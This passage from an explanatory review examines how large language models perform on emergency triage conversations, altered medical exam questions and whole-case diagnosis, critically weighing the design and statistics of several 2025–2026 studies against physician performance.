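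Psychologists use "anchoring" to mean the undue influence of early information, even when it is arbitrary. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* gives random numbers as an example of an anchor. A chief complaint, by contrast, is real evidence, and the first two ESI questions depend heavily on it. Moving the complaint to the end restored the scores, so its position mattered little here. The results suggest that the models relied on information about what was wrong with the patient, wherever it appeared, and that the remaining details improved their answers very little.

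Relying on early information can also be sensible. In *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, Bontrup (2026) tested 16 models that assign a probability to each triage category. The best one recognised emergencies with an AUROC of 0.87, using demographics, chief complaints, risk factors and answers about red flags (warning signs of serious illness).

Doctors anchor as well. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied emergency patients who were short of breath. According to Respiratory Therapy, physicians were one-third less likely to test for a blood clot in the lungs when the visit reason mentioned heart failure, although clots later turned out to be equally common whether or not heart failure was mentioned.

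None of the alterations changed a fact. Deleting turns shows whether a model needs them, but a full perturbation test would also raise the man's pulse from 88 to 118 and check whether his level moved from 3 to 2. An unchanged κ does not show whether individual levels moved, because corrections and new errors could cancel out.

### Extracting facts and using them

Srirag and colleagues argue that more evidence fails to help because the models don't use it properly, rather than because they overlook it. They removed the opening of each conversation and asked each model to infer the chief complaint from the later turns. The answers resembled the recorded complaints fairly closely, with an average similarity of 0.66 to 0.72 on a scale where 1 is identical in meaning. This also helps explain why deleting the opening did so little harm by the end of the conversation.

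Claude and GPT then listed red flags in the later turns. In simulated conversations, both models identified an average of 3.8 red flags for patients at level 1 and 1.8 for patients at level 5. The later turns therefore contained signs of urgency that these two models could find.

To measure how well models used the evidence, the researchers calculated surprisal, which is low when a model gives the reference level a high probability:

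surprisal = −ln P(reference level | conversation so far)

A probability of 50 per cent gives a surprisal of 0.69, and spreading the probability evenly over five levels gives 1.61. If a model integrates evidence well, its surprisal should fall as the conversation goes on. Surprisal rose in all four models tested on the simulated conversations. It rose from 2.22 to 2.96 for Qwen 3.5 9B, which corresponds to a drop in typical probability from 11 to 5 per cent, and from 8.45 to 10.27 for Gemma 4 31B.

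The rise in surprisal is a bad sign, but surprisal depends on both how often a model is wrong and how sure it is. If a model gives the wrong level a probability of 99 per cent and the right one 1 per cent, its surprisal is 4.6. If more text shifts those probabilities to 99.9 and 0.1 per cent, surprisal rises to 6.9, although the model's answer is the same. Gemma 4 31B had the highest surprisal of the four models but also the best agreement with the reference levels, so its surprisal must largely reflect overconfidence. Since agreement hardly changed for the Gemma models, much of their rise in surprisal may have come from growing confidence in existing mistakes. A doctor would still want to know about this overconfidence, but it is a different fault from drawing the wrong conclusion from new facts.

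The researchers measured surprisal only in the open Gemma and Qwen models, because it requires access to a model's probabilities, and used different models, Claude and GPT, to extract the red flags. On the clinician-written conversations, surprisal rose in three of the open models and fell in Gemma 4 E4B, from 4.64 to 4.04.

### Clinicians on the same conversations

In another experiment, the models could choose at each checkpoint whether to assign a level or wait for more of the conversation, much like the models that could request more evidence about synthetic patients. Three clinicians did the same with 50 of the simulated conversations. They had a guide to the ESI rules but saw neither the reference levels nor the models' answers.

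| Who decided | κ at the moment of deciding |
|---|---|
| Clinician 1, doctor with 2 years in emergency care | 0.929 |
| Clinician 2, nurse with 1 year | 0.943 |
| Clinician 3, doctor with 3 months | 0.887 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.295 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.280 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.215 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.195 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.016 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.009 |

(The paper's abstract gives the clinicians' upper figure as 0.929, but its table of results lists 0.943.)

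The clinicians tended to wait longer than the models before deciding. Across all the simulated conversations, the models had decided in 68 to 89 per cent of cases by the halfway checkpoint. But early decisions explain only part of the gap, because κ was still between 0.33 and 0.46 when the models had to read every simulated conversation to the end.

A κ above 0.9 still allows for many errors here, because the patients were spread across all five levels, which makes D_chance large, at about 4. A κ of 0.943 is compatible with placing 11 of 50 patients one level too high or too low, and 0.887 with 23 of 50. The clinicians may therefore have been no more accurate than their colleagues in ordinary practice. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits that classed 32.2 per cent as mistriaged. In *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System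 using the Emergency Severity Index*, nurses and physicians at one hospital agreed with a weighted κ of 0.701, but an ordinary mix of patients includes few at the extremes, which tends to lower κ for the same number of mistakes.

The three clinicians are co-authors of the paper, and 50 conversations is a small sample, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance. It is also the best evidence that the simulated conversations contained enough information to triage most patients roughly correctly. The researchers did not have the clinicians assign a level after the opening, so the study does not show how much the later turns improved human decisions.

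### What the conversations left out

Some of the drop from complete records to conversations may come from how LLMs generated the conversations. *TriageSim* (Srirag, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the program that produced 375 of the 425 conversations, in which one LLM plays the nurse and another plays the patient. The patient LLM receives a personality, a chief complaint and a pain level, but not the symptoms in the record, so it has to make up answers about them. The nurse LLM receives a vital sign only if it requests it. A conversation can therefore omit or contradict facts in the record.

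An emergency clinician who checked 50 of these conversations agreed with nearly all the red flags that the simulated nurse had noted. This agreement shows that the conversations made medical sense, but not that they matched the original patients. Three other LLMs scored an average κ of only 0.26 on the full transcripts. *TriageSim* attributes this to the models' clinical reasoning rather than to the transcripts. The clinicians' high scores support this explanation, although invented symptoms could still mislead a model more than they would a person.

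The other 50 simulated conversations came from the system described in *ELICITED*, where the patient's answers have to match facts in the record. There, a simple statistical classifier became more accurate as those facts accumulated, reaching 59 per cent after ten rounds, compared with 42 per cent for always guessing the most common level, so the later turns carry useful information. Srirag and colleagues pooled the two kinds of conversation, so their results don't show whether the models used later turns better when the answers came from real records.

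Extended reasoning did not raise the level at which scores plateaued. At the end of the simulated conversations, it lowered κ for all six models, by between 0.02 and 0.10. Gemma 4 E4B was a partial exception on the clinician-written conversations. With reasoning on, it improved from 0.202 at the opening to 0.510 at the end, though it scored 0.580 without reasoning. By contrast, reasoning helped GPT-5.4 greatly on the logic puzzles. The difference suggests that the difficulty in triage is not mainly due to too little opportunity to work through the steps.

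The models may have followed the written rules too literally. The prompt ordered an upgrade from level 3 to level 2 for any vital sign in the danger zone, where a nurse might use judgement. A model that applied the rule strictly would disagree with the nurse more often once it had the patient's pulse. This cannot explain the whole result, because the models had the same rule when they did better on complete records. Comparing their answers with both the written rules and the nurses' levels would show how much it matters.

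Models can also combine evidence over several turns in other tasks. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that strong models' final diagnoses were about as accurate when they received a case in stages as when they received it all at once.

### Triage studies with other results

Models do well in some studies of real patients. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, ChatGPT 4o chose the same triage level as physicians for 76.1 per cent of children, while nurses did so for 53.1 per cent and Grok 3 for 47.0 per cent. The two chatbots differed widely on the same task, so a result for one LLM is little evidence of how another will perform.

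The closest contrary result comes from *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, which used recordings of real conversations between nurses and patients. Its LLM-based system reached a weighted kappa of 0.800 and did better than the nurses' usual triage. But the study included only 657 of 73,236 visits, fewer than 1 per cent, and few of those patients were in the most urgent categories. The researchers warn of extreme selection bias and of overfitting, so the system may have learned patterns peculiar to this sample. The result shows that a system built on an LLM can do well with real conversations, but not that an off-the-shelf chatbot would.

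A much larger study found a more modest result, even without the difficulty of a conversation. Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, gave GPT-5-mini the clinical notes of two children at a time, drawn from 228,104 visits. It picked the sicker child 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and did better when the two differed more in urgency. Six LLMs averaged 89 per cent on 50 written cases in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, but the right answer in half of those cases was to go to the emergency department immediately.

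Triage conversations are still hard for newer models. In *ELICITED*, Claude Fable 5 read completed conversations and reached a κ of 0.517, while GPT-5.6 reached 0.400. Claude Fable 5 rated patients as less urgent than the nurse had in 41 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.6 did so in 37 per cent. Both reported lower confidence when they placed a patient from the two most urgent levels in the two least urgent, which could help a hospital flag such cases for a nurse to check. Most of the open models with enough of these errors to compare were at least as confident in them as in their correct answers.

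## Medical exam questions with the correct answer replaced

Medical licensing exams have an official answer key, so scoring them doesn't depend on one nurse's judgement, as it does in the triage studies. But LLMs now do so well on these exams that ordinary questions barely distinguish old models from new ones. In *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (Florea, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 averaged 95.2 per cent on practice material for the three US licensing exams, less than 3 points above the much older GPT-4o. To find out how models reach such scores, researchers have altered exam questions or written new ones in which relying on familiar patterns leads to a wrong answer.

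### Ruling out every other option

*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) gives this example: A scientist watches a heart muscle cell beating in a dish. Which step does the cell most directly need to relax?

- Sodium flows into the cell.
- Calcium flows in from the cell's internal store.
- Calcium flows out.
- Calcium flows in from outside the cell.

Calcium makes the muscle contract, so the third option is right. Suppose "None of the provided options" now takes its place. Two of the remaining options move calcium in the wrong direction, and an inflow of sodium is what sets off a beat. A student who can reject all three should choose "None" as easily as she chose the original answer. Her inference has a quantifier in it:

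"None" is right if and only if, for every other option o, o is wrong.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) based a test on this idea, using a substitution that *None of the Others* (2025) had proposed for telling reasoning from memorisation. They replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers" in 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions. A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice for 68 of them. Six models, all from 2024 or early 2025, answered both versions with a prompt that asked for a chain of thought.

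The paper's table labels the models only by number, and the text matches the middle three drops in accuracy to different models. The last two columns below show both versions.

| Original, % correct | Altered, % correct | Fall, points | Model by the table's numbering | Model by the running text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92.6 | 83.8 | 8.8 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| 95.6 | 79.4 | 16.2 | o3-mini | o3-mini |
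| 88.2 | 61.8 | 26.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
| 92.6 | 58.8 | 33.8 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 85.3 | 48.5 | 36.8 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| 80.9 | 42.6 | 38.2 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 85.29 to 48.53 per cent according to the table, but from 88.24 to 61.76 per cent according to the text. Scimex's press summary, *AI may be good at parroting medical answers*, uses the figures from the text. In both sets of figures, the two reasoning models lost far less than the other four. All six models wrote out their steps, so the reasoning models' advantage probably comes from their training and not just from writing out steps.

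The study is small and its statistics have problems. Bedi and colleagues report that even DeepSeek-R1's drop of six correct answers was significant. Under the exact version of their test, the drop is significant only if the model never got an altered question right after getting the original wrong. One such case would raise p from 0.03 to 0.07. The endpoints of their confidence intervals are all multiples of 1/74, not 1/68, so the intervals seem to come from a different set of questions.

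### Would people's scores fall too?

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should score the same on both versions, because the clinical reasoning hasn't changed. That is true of someone who knows every answer. Most examinees know some answers firmly and choose the most plausible option for the rest. Let k be the share of questions an examinee is sure of, and g the chance that her best guess on the others is right:

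original score = k + (1 − k)g

altered score = k

On the altered questions her guesses are always wrong, because she picks a listed option and none of them is correct. With k = 0.5 and g = 0.7, her score drops from 85 to 50 per cent, which almost exactly matches the second-largest fall in the table, even though she has memorised nothing and guesses well on the original questions. No doctors or students took the altered test, so nobody knows how far their scores would drop.

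Removing the best answer can also make the second-best answer correct, because exam questions often ask for the "most likely" diagnosis or "next best" step. The clinician did not accept "None" as the answer to 32 of the 100 altered questions. Even the muscle cell question is less clear than it looks. A heart cell expels calcium partly by letting sodium in through the same exchanger, so a well-informed student might reasonably choose sodium once the better answer is gone.

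### The same change on newer models

Cocchieri and colleagues repeated the substitution with newer models on 3,154 questions from three medical sets. It lowered accuracy more than any other change they tried. In one other version, they asked the questions without options, and in another they told the models to pick the three wrong options. The table gives the percentage correct, averaged over the three sets.

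| Model | No options shown | Pick the three wrong options | Right answer replaced by "None" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8 | 90.1 | 64.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.6 | 82.2 | 55.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.3 | 86.0 | 63.5 |

Partial knowledge cannot explain all of this. GPT-5-mini produced the right answer unaided to 86 per cent of the questions, so it should have noticed more often that the answer was missing. It scored 90 per cent when asked to pick out wrong options, but this doesn't show that it can reject each one on its merits. It could have found the right option first and selected the rest, a method that doesn't work when no option is right.

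The models also seem biased against answering that none of the listed options is correct. Cocchieri and colleagues hid the questions and showed only the options. On MedQA items where "None" was correct, GPT-5-mini picked it 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. People who have sat many exams may well share that bias. Some answers marked wrong may also have been defensible, because an LLM, not a clinician, screened out the questions that depended on comparing options. GPT-5-mini and Gemini ran with low reasoning effort.

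### Questions written to trap habits

Psychologists call it the Einstellung effect when a familiar method stops someone from seeing a better one. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 multiple-choice questions to provoke it, and first released them in February 2025 as M-ARC. Each question uses at least one of three traps:

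- a familiar cue appears beside a fact that rules out the familiar answer;
- treatment looks tempting, but the right choice is to seek more information, an option that 53 of the questions offer;
- a measurement lies near a standard cut-off, but the patient's circumstances make that cut-off the wrong one.

In one question, a patient takes an anticoagulant, which usually points towards a brain bleed, but has no brain. Kim and colleagues treat the bleed as logically impossible. A doctor could object that an "intracranial" bleed is one inside the skull, where blood can also collect around the brain, and that a living patient must have at least a brainstem. Other errors are clear-cut. For example, when asked about a doubtful blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, o1 invented a cuff that measures blood pressure on the forehead.

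Unlike the replaced-answer study, this one compared the models with physicians. The five physicians averaged 66 per cent, while the best models were DeepSeek-R1 with 52 per cent, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50, and o1 with 48. The traps misled the physicians too, and most of them got 20 of the questions wrong. Over 15 runs, DeepSeek-R1 was reliably right on nine of those 20 and reliably wrong on eight.

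Kim and colleagues concede that they have not shown that the questions measure the Einstellung effect. A matching question without the trap, such as the same patient with a normal brain, would show whether the trap caused the error. *MedEinst* (2026), a later benchmark that uses counterfactual diagnosis, also reports that LLMs are prone to the effect.

### Seventy-seven models on hard questions

Physicians no longer lead on M-ARC. In *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?*, Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau (2026) gave M-ARC to newer models as part of an evaluation of 77 LLMs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78 per cent. They also used MedAgentsBench, a collection of 862 difficult questions, and MetaMedQA, which adds choices such as "none of the above" and "I don't know" to MedQA and makes some questions unanswerable. Their MetaMedQA sample matched the 100 MedQA questions in MedAgentsBench, so the last two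 columns of the table compare versions of the same questions.

| Model | M-ARC | Hard MedQA questions | MetaMedQA version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 23 | 23 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 45 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53 | 53 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 56 | 54 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78 | 59 | 52 |
| o3 | 68 | 78 | 64 |

Kim and colleagues had made their questions public, so recall may have helped some of the newer models. Still, a score of 78 is hard to reconcile with the idea that next-token training permanently limits LLMs to familiar answers. The extra choices in MetaMedQA lowered all five models' scores by 6 to 14 points, with the largest drop for o3, a reasoning model.

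Merenda and colleagues stress that the models did poorly overall. Many of the open models failed to beat random choice on several sets of questions, and even the best struggled to pass 50 per cent. But MedAgentsBench includes only questions that fewer than half of its test systems answered correctly. This selection lowers the scores of models similar to those systems but doesn't affect random guessing. The effect is clearest on PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts, where random choice scored 30 per cent and o3 scored 23.

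The paper's most specific claim is that LLMs have an intrinsic weakness in induction, or inferring a general conclusion from particular observations. But all 50 of its induction questions come from PubMedQA, so the low scores could reflect weak induction or just the way the designers filtered that set.

In one of the paper's examples, Llama 3.3 70B does seem to have followed a surface cue. A young man's lips and tongue swell after a football hits his face, as has happened to him before. He has no rash and his blood pressure is normal. The model chose epinephrine, the usual drug for a severe allergic reaction. The history instead suggests hereditary angioedema, an inherited protein deficiency, for which fresh frozen plasma was the most effective treatment among the answer choices.

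### New exams with ordinary questions

The models scored highest on questions that nobody had altered or chosen for difficulty. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the January 2026 exams that rank Spanish candidates for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The exams had 839 valid questions with four options each. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort answered 94.8 per cent correctly, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the main comparison, answered about 85 per cent. The average candidate scored 65 per cent in medicine, 61 in pharmacy and 56 in nursing.

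The researchers trained a classifier with no medical knowledge to test how well superficial cues could predict the right answer. It used 11 features, including each option's length, its position, words such as "always" and its overlap with the question. It scored 34.4 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Nearly all of the improvement over guessing came from exam writers' tendency to make the right option the longest. Always choosing the longest option scored 34.6 per cent.

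An LLM can score higher than this from the options alone. With the questions hidden and the options otherwise unchanged, the three models that Cocchieri and colleagues tested scored between about 37 and 52 per cent on their exam sets. These scores are still far below 95 per cent, so cues in the options cannot explain most of the Spanish scores. The models were also not simply repeating popular mistakes. On 147 questions where more candidates chose a particular wrong option than the right one, candidates averaged 24 per cent and the models averaged 80.

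Word-for-word recall is also an unlikely explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025, before the exams, although García-Hidalgo and colleagues did not check for questions recycled from earlier years. A second study, *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026), shares some authors with M-ARC and used new questions. Six leading models wrote 300 exam questions, and the researchers found no near-duplicates in the public sets they searched. The models then scored between 86 and 92 per cent. On a sample of 90 questions, physicians scored 85.6 per cent and the models as a group 94.4, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison gave the models an advantage, because they had written and vetted the questions and got credit as a group whenever three of the six were right.

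These exams cannot rule out subtler kinds of pattern matching. A model could still follow a cue in the case description, as Llama did with the swollen tongue, or generalise from the many similar cases in its training text. In most exam questions the familiar association leads to the right answer, as it does for a metformin patient with healthy kidneys. Many questions may not require much inference. When Claude Opus classified GPT-5.2's explanations for 238 correct answers, it labelled 59 per cent as factual recall and 35 per cent as clinical reasoning, though for medicine alone it labelled 37 per cent as recall and 62 per cent as reasoning. No clinician checked those labels. García-Hidalgo and colleagues plan to rewrite the questions in controlled ways, which would test whether the models' answers depend on the details of a case.

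## Diagnosing whole cases

Exam questions present the relevant findings together and usually include the right diagnosis among the options. A doctor with a new patient starts without these, and must decide what to ask and which tests to order before naming a disease. In two studies published in 2026, systems built on LLMs did this kind of work more accurately than physicians, which is the strongest clinical evidence in favour of LLMs. Other studies from the same year found that models' intermediate steps could be weak even when their diagnoses were correct.

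### Questions and tests, one at a time

In October 2026 the journal *Science* published a study of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which the company announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). An orchestrator is a program that guides an LLM through a task with a series of prompts. In the study, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to a Korean news report, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), general physicians got 22 per cent right without references and 36 per cent with textbooks and web searches. On more typical cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

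*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in an earlier version of the study that used older models. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. For example, a man in Argentina has a fever and low blood oxygen, and a scan shows cloudy patches in his lungs. The physician or AI system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A separate LLM, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it specifically. The physician or system must name the test they want, because a request for "blood work" is too vague.

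Many requests were for tests that the published case didn't mention. At first the gatekeeper replied that these results were not available, but this hinted that the tests weren't relevant to the diagnosis, so the researchers had it make up plausible results instead. Because the gatekeeper had access to the diagnosis, the made-up results could have revealed it. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis.

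An LLM, o3, graded the final diagnoses and counted one as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the published diagnosis. MAI-DxO also used o3 in its main tests, so the grading might have been biased in the system's favour. But when physicians graded 112 diagnoses themselves, they disagreed with o3 on only five, and thought its grade was too strict in four of those.

Recall is also unlikely to explain the results. Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 most recent cases, most of them published after the models' training data ended, and the system did about as well on these as on the older ones.

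### What the panel adds to the model

MAI-DxO has one LLM play five doctors, who discuss the case before each step:

- One ranks the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- One chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between them.
- One looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
- One argues for cheaper tests where they would be as informative.
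- One checks that the requests are valid and the discussion is consistent.

The first two roles roughly follow Bayes' rule, which says how much a finding should change the odds between two diagnoses, A and B:

odds of B against A after the finding = odds before × P(finding | B) / P(finding | A)

One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had become intoxicated by swallowing hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 focused on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a total cost of $3,431. From the first round with the panel, the same model considered poisons available in the hospital, and it asked about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test found raised acetone. The total cost was $795.

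A hypothetical example shows why the choice of test matters. Suppose antibiotic toxicity is initially six times as likely as sanitiser poisoning, and acetone is raised in 90 per cent of poisonings but only 5 per cent of toxicity cases. Raised acetone is then 18 times as likely with poisoning as with toxicity, so finding it moves the odds from 6 to 1 against poisoning to 3 to 1 in favour. A normal brain scan, however expensive, leaves the odds unchanged if it is equally likely with either diagnosis.

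Nori and colleagues chose this case as an illustration. The table gives their overall results. The physicians saw only the 56 recent cases, while the models' figures cover all 304.

| Who diagnosed | Correct, % | Average cost per case, $ |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, without references | 19.9 | 2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3 | 2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6 | 7,850 |
| o3 with the panel and a budget | 79.9 | 2,396 |
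| o3 with the panel, no budget | 81.9 | 4,735 |
| o3 with several panels in parallel | 85.5 | 7,184 |

Most of the accuracy came from the underlying model. Adding one panel to o3 cut costs by 40 per cent and raised accuracy by about 3 points, though the gain in accuracy could be due to chance. Weaker models gained more accuracy, and the average improvement across models was 11 points. The panel is only a set of prompts, so those models must already have been capable of better answers than they gave to a plain prompt, as with the incomplete clinical scores.

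The comparison with physicians is less informative than the size of the gap suggests. The 21 doctors in the earlier version were all generalists, and they spent about 12 minutes on each case. As 박 reports, TechCrunch objected that hospitals give such cases to specialists or teams. Nori and colleagues themselves say that nobody should expect a single doctor to master the full range of these cases. An LLM is trained on text from every specialty, so some of its lead reflects broader knowledge. The physicians improved from 22 to 36 per cent with references, which suggests that some of their errors came from missing knowledge.

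That objection applies less to the emergency cases, because they were more typical. But those cases were still simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish what would happen to patients. The journal cases also included no healthy people, so they can't show how often the system would diagnose a healthy person with a disease.

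### Emergency patients at an early stage

Brodeur and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1 in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, which also appeared in *Science*. According to Nori and colleagues, a 2024 version of the study gave the model each difficult journal case all at once and asked for possible diagnoses and the best next test. It also used teaching cases, which were easier.

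The published study included real emergency department cases. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that o1 gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 per cent of them, compared with 55 per cent for physicians. Rock-Torcivia's *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (2026) specifies that the 67 per cent applies to early cases, when doctors know least about the patient.

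At each stage, the model saw only the information available by then. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, says in OnPage's *AI matched or beat physicians on real-world clinical reasoning* that the researchers did not pre-process the data at all. Most comparisons of doctors with AI use simulated cases and structured narratives, according to the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026). Whoever writes such a case has already decided which facts matter, which is part of diagnosis. With real records, o1 had to decide which facts mattered itself.

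Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) notes that the model worked from text alone, whereas a doctor at the bedside can also see and hear the patient. The result is more encouraging than that of the triage study, in which models hardly improved as conversations went on, but naming a disease and rating its urgency are different tasks.

### Explanations that match the diagnosis

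Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, used models' explanations to try to find out how they reached their diagnoses, since a correct diagnosis alone does not reveal this. They gave ten LLMs the records of patients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg, including notes, laboratory results, scans and radiology reports. Pairs of specialists agreed on reference diagnoses for 300 patients and wrote down their reasons. A jury of three LLMs then scored the models' answers from 1 to 5.

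On 139 cases chosen largely at random, GPT-5.1 averaged 3.45 for diagnosis, and the weakest model averaged 3.06. The hospital doctors' recorded diagnoses averaged 2.88, but those doctors worked under the time pressure of a busy ward, which the specialists and the models did not face.

Across all ten models, the diagnosis and explanation scores had a correlation of 0.85 (1 would mean that both ranked the answers in the same order). The two scores never differed by three points or more. Bassett and colleagues write that whether LLMs reason like physicians is beyond the scope of their work, yet they conclude that this connection "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis". They report 3,033 case-model pairs, but ten models and 300 cases allow at most 3,000, and the models returned only 2,734 diagnoses.

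The larger problem is that a model can write an explanation to fit a diagnosis it has already reached. Someone who recognised acute hepatitis B because it resembled earlier cases could then list the usual grounds for the diagnosis and find them in the patient's record. Both scores would be high, just as they would be if the person had reasoned from those grounds to the diagnosis. The correlation is evidence against models attaching the same vague explanation to every diagnosis, but a pattern matcher could also give specific explanations.

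One of the paper's examples shows that an explanation can score highly while leaving out key evidence. A patient had sudden weakness on the right side and could no longer speak normally. The specialists concluded that a blocked artery was the most likely cause because the brain scan showed no bleeding. The model gave the same diagnosis but wrote only that the scan "would help rule out haemorrhage", without saying what it showed. The specialists still gave its reasoning 5 out of 5.

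Much of the correlation may also result from how the explanations were scored. The paper defines the reasoning score as a measure of how closely an explanation matched the specialists' reasoning, and an argument for the wrong disease can hardly match their argument for the right one. The paper is also inconsistent about what the jury saw. One passage says the jury never had access to the specialists' reasoning, but another says that a human panel that did receive it worked under conditions much like the jury's. If the jury did not see the reasoning, it would have had little except the reference diagnosis to judge an explanation by.

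A mistake in the study provides some independent evidence. The researchers first gave the models the radiology reports as images too small to read, and had to rerun every case. Readable reports raised the overall scores of six of the seven models they compared, so the answers depended partly on the reports' contents. But a radiology report often comes close to naming the disease, so using it may require little inference.

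The traced preeclampsia diagnosis is better evidence of an intermediate step, because suppressing that step changed the model's answer. Researchers without access to a model's weights could alter the record instead. In the hepatitis case, the explanation cited a positive test for IgM antibodies, which usually indicate a recent infection. Researchers could change that result and any others that depend on it, then check whether the model still calls the infection acute.

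### Early lists and final answers

Rao and colleagues (2026) examined the steps before the final diagnosis in *Large language model performance and clinical reasoning tasks*. They tested 21 models on 29 written cases, revealing the information in stages. The models got the final diagnosis right more than 90 per cent of the time but did poorly earlier, when they had to list the diseases that could explain the symptoms (the differential diagnosis). M3 Global Research reports that the models tended to settle on one diagnosis too soon when several were possible, and that Rao and colleagues do not consider them ready to make clinical decisions on their own.

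A list is harder to score than a single answer because it can be partly right. Suppose a complete list has five diseases, and a model has a 70 per cent chance of including each one, independently of the others. The model averages 70 per cent if partly correct lists earn partial credit, but about 17 per cent (0.7⁵) if only complete lists count. A model can therefore score low under the strict rule even if it usually names the disease the patient has.

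The difference in what counts as success may also explain why Brodeur and colleagues found strong performance at an early stage. Their emergency test asked whether the model had identified the patient's disease or something very close to it. A model can do that and still omit other diseases that a doctor should rule out. A list is complete in the sense that matters for safety only if:

for every dangerous disease d that the findings leave open, d is on the list.

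A model assessing someone with chest pain might correctly name a heart attack but omit a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. It would be right about most patients, but the omission could be fatal for the few with a tear.

Bayes' rule explains how a model can recover from a bad early list. Suppose it starts with odds of 50 to 1 against the patient's true disease, relative to the leading alternative, and leaves it off the list. A biopsy result is then 1,000 times as likely with the true disease as with the alternative. The odds become 20 to 1 in favour, and the final answer is right. Written cases often end with a decisive finding, so accuracy at the end is weak evidence of how well the model weighed the less conclusive findings before it.

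In *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit*, four models were no more accurate with real patients' complete records than with data from the first 24 hours. GPT-5.1's first choice was right for 64.7 per cent of patients with the early data and 59.2 per cent with the full record, a drop that could be due to chance.

### Points for steps that nobody requested

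The most detailed test of intermediate steps is *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Physicians in China divided the ideal response to each question into points and linked each medical claim to a passage in a guideline or another source. An LLM then checked whether responses earned each point. It agreed with the majority of three physicians on 94.5 per cent of 1,296 sampled judgements.

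Ten models averaged 0.976 for clinical safety, 0.543 for clinical reasoning and 0.236 for evidence-based decisions, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The evidence-based score covers finding the right rule, citing its source and recommending what to do next.

The hardest part used 365 real laboratory reports that did not state the clinical problem. One of the paper's examples concerns the risk of liver scarring in people with fatty liver disease, which doctors can estimate with the FIB-4 index:

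FIB-4 = (age × AST) / (platelets × √ALT)

AST and ALT are liver enzymes. For a hypothetical 60-year-old with an AST of 50, an ALT of 36 and a platelet count of 150, the index is 3,000 / 900, or about 3.3. Doctors commonly treat a result above 2.67 as a sign of high risk. The laboratory report would list the three test results but not the index, so a model has to identify the calculation as useful.

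The table gives the ten models' average scores for each step on these reports.

| What the response had to contain | Average score |
|---|---|
| The relevant abnormal results | 0.770 |
| Any useful calculation, done correctly | 0.392 |
| The rule that applies, with a named source | 0.165 |
| A correct judgement of this patient by that rule | 0.366 |
| Suitable next steps | 0.160 |
| None of the listed dangerous errors | 0.955 |

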